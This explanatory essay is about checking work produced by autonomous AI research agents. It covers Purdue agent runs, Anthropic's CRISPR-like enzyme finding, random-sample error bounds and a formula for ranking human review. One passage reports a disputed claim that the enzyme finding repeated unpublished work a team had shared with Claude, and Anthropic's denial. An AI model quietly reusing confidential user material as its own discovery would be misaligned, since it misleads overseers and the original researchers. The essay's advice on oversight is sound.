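At Purdue, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field and access to papers and software, and told them to keep making correct and useful progress. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

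A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents also used proofs or calculations where they could. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They do not claim that all the results are correct or new.

Other scientists have a smaller version of the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 US and UK scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

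Anthropic's enzyme search shows how little checking may be possible at first. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anyone can look for the same pattern in the same data, but the pattern doesn't reveal what the enzymes do. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts did not know either when it announced the finding. Even a confident explanation from more agents would still need to be tested in a laboratory.

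The finding's novelty is also in dispute. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not trained on user transcripts and the biology team cannot access them.

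The agents in the zeta run downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already proved their result. That was a sensible check, but even a thorough literature search can't find work that is unpublished or otherwise unavailable to the agents. A report of a new finding should therefore list what the agents searched and when, and experts in the field should see it before anyone announces a discovery.

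### What a clean sample can show

If people can't review everything, they can review a random sample. Suppose a run produces 1,000 results, and reviewers check 60 drawn at random and find no errors. If a share $p$ of all the results is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is about

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is 4.6%, so if 50 of the 1,000 results were wrong, about one sample in 22 would contain none of them. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 5%. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the sample can't show that.

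An approximation for the upper limit is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of results checked without finding an error. It works well when the sample is a small fraction of all the results. Reducing the limit to 1% takes much more checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10 of the 1,000 results are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 260 and find no errors.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half of the errors, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, or about 100 wrong results. Adding a few results with known errors to the sample makes it possible to estimate the share that reviewers miss.

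The limit also applies only if every result was equally likely to be selected. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 results have formal proofs and are all correct, while 70 of the other 700 are wrong. Reviewers who choose 60 results with formal proofs will find no errors, although 7% of the 1,000 results are wrong. A random sample of 60 from all 1,000 would contain about four errors on average, and would contain none only about 1% of the time.

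Honest reviewers can still choose a misleading sample, because they naturally start with the results they understand or find most interesting. Unless Gusev and Bernal Neira randomly chose which results to check, the lack of major errors in those results puts no statistical limit on errors in the rest.

### Spending scarce human review

A random sample estimates how many results are wrong, but it treats a minor calculation and a lemma behind 40 other results alike. Reviewers should spend most of their time where an hour of checking prevents the most damage. A rough score for each result is

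$$V = \frac{p\,d\,L}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the result is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer would notice, $L$ is the damage if the error gets through, and $t$ is the number of hours the review takes. The damage includes harm to other results that rely on this one. In the following invented example, one unit of damage is the harm from one ordinary wrong result.

| Result | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ | $t$ | $V$ |
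|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation that existing code can repeat | 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Lemma behind 40 other results | 5% | 80% | 41 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Claim that would start an expensive experiment | 20% | 50% | 30 | 40 | 0.075 |
| Minor theorem that nothing else uses | 10% | 60% | 1 | 40 | 0.0015 |

The calculation comes first because checking it takes only 15 minutes, even though little depends on it. The lemma comes second, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. The expensive claim and the minor theorem take equally long to check, but checking the expensive claim prevents 50 times as much expected damage.

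Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and an agent's own estimate of $p$ may be far too low. The score is still useful when results differ by a factor of ten or more, as they often will. A team can apply it as follows:

1. List the claims that someone plans to publish, act on or build on. The other results can wait.
2. Run the cheap automated checks on all of the listed claims, such as compiling proofs, repeating calculations and confirming quotations.
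3. Record which claims rely on which others, and count everything that would fail if each one were wrong.
4. Work through the claims in order of their score. For a machine-checked theorem, review the statement and definitions and leave the proof to the software. For an empirical claim, start with the original data and the step from the data to the conclusion.
5. Ask an expert who did not guide the run whether each important result is new and worth having.
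6. Reserve perhaps a fifth of the review time for a random sample of the listed claims that have not had human review. If it contains an error, look for the same mistake elsewhere and revise the scores.
7. Label everything else as unreviewed, including in the briefs for later agents. If the unreviewed results that people want to use keep piling up, pause the run until the reviewers catch up.
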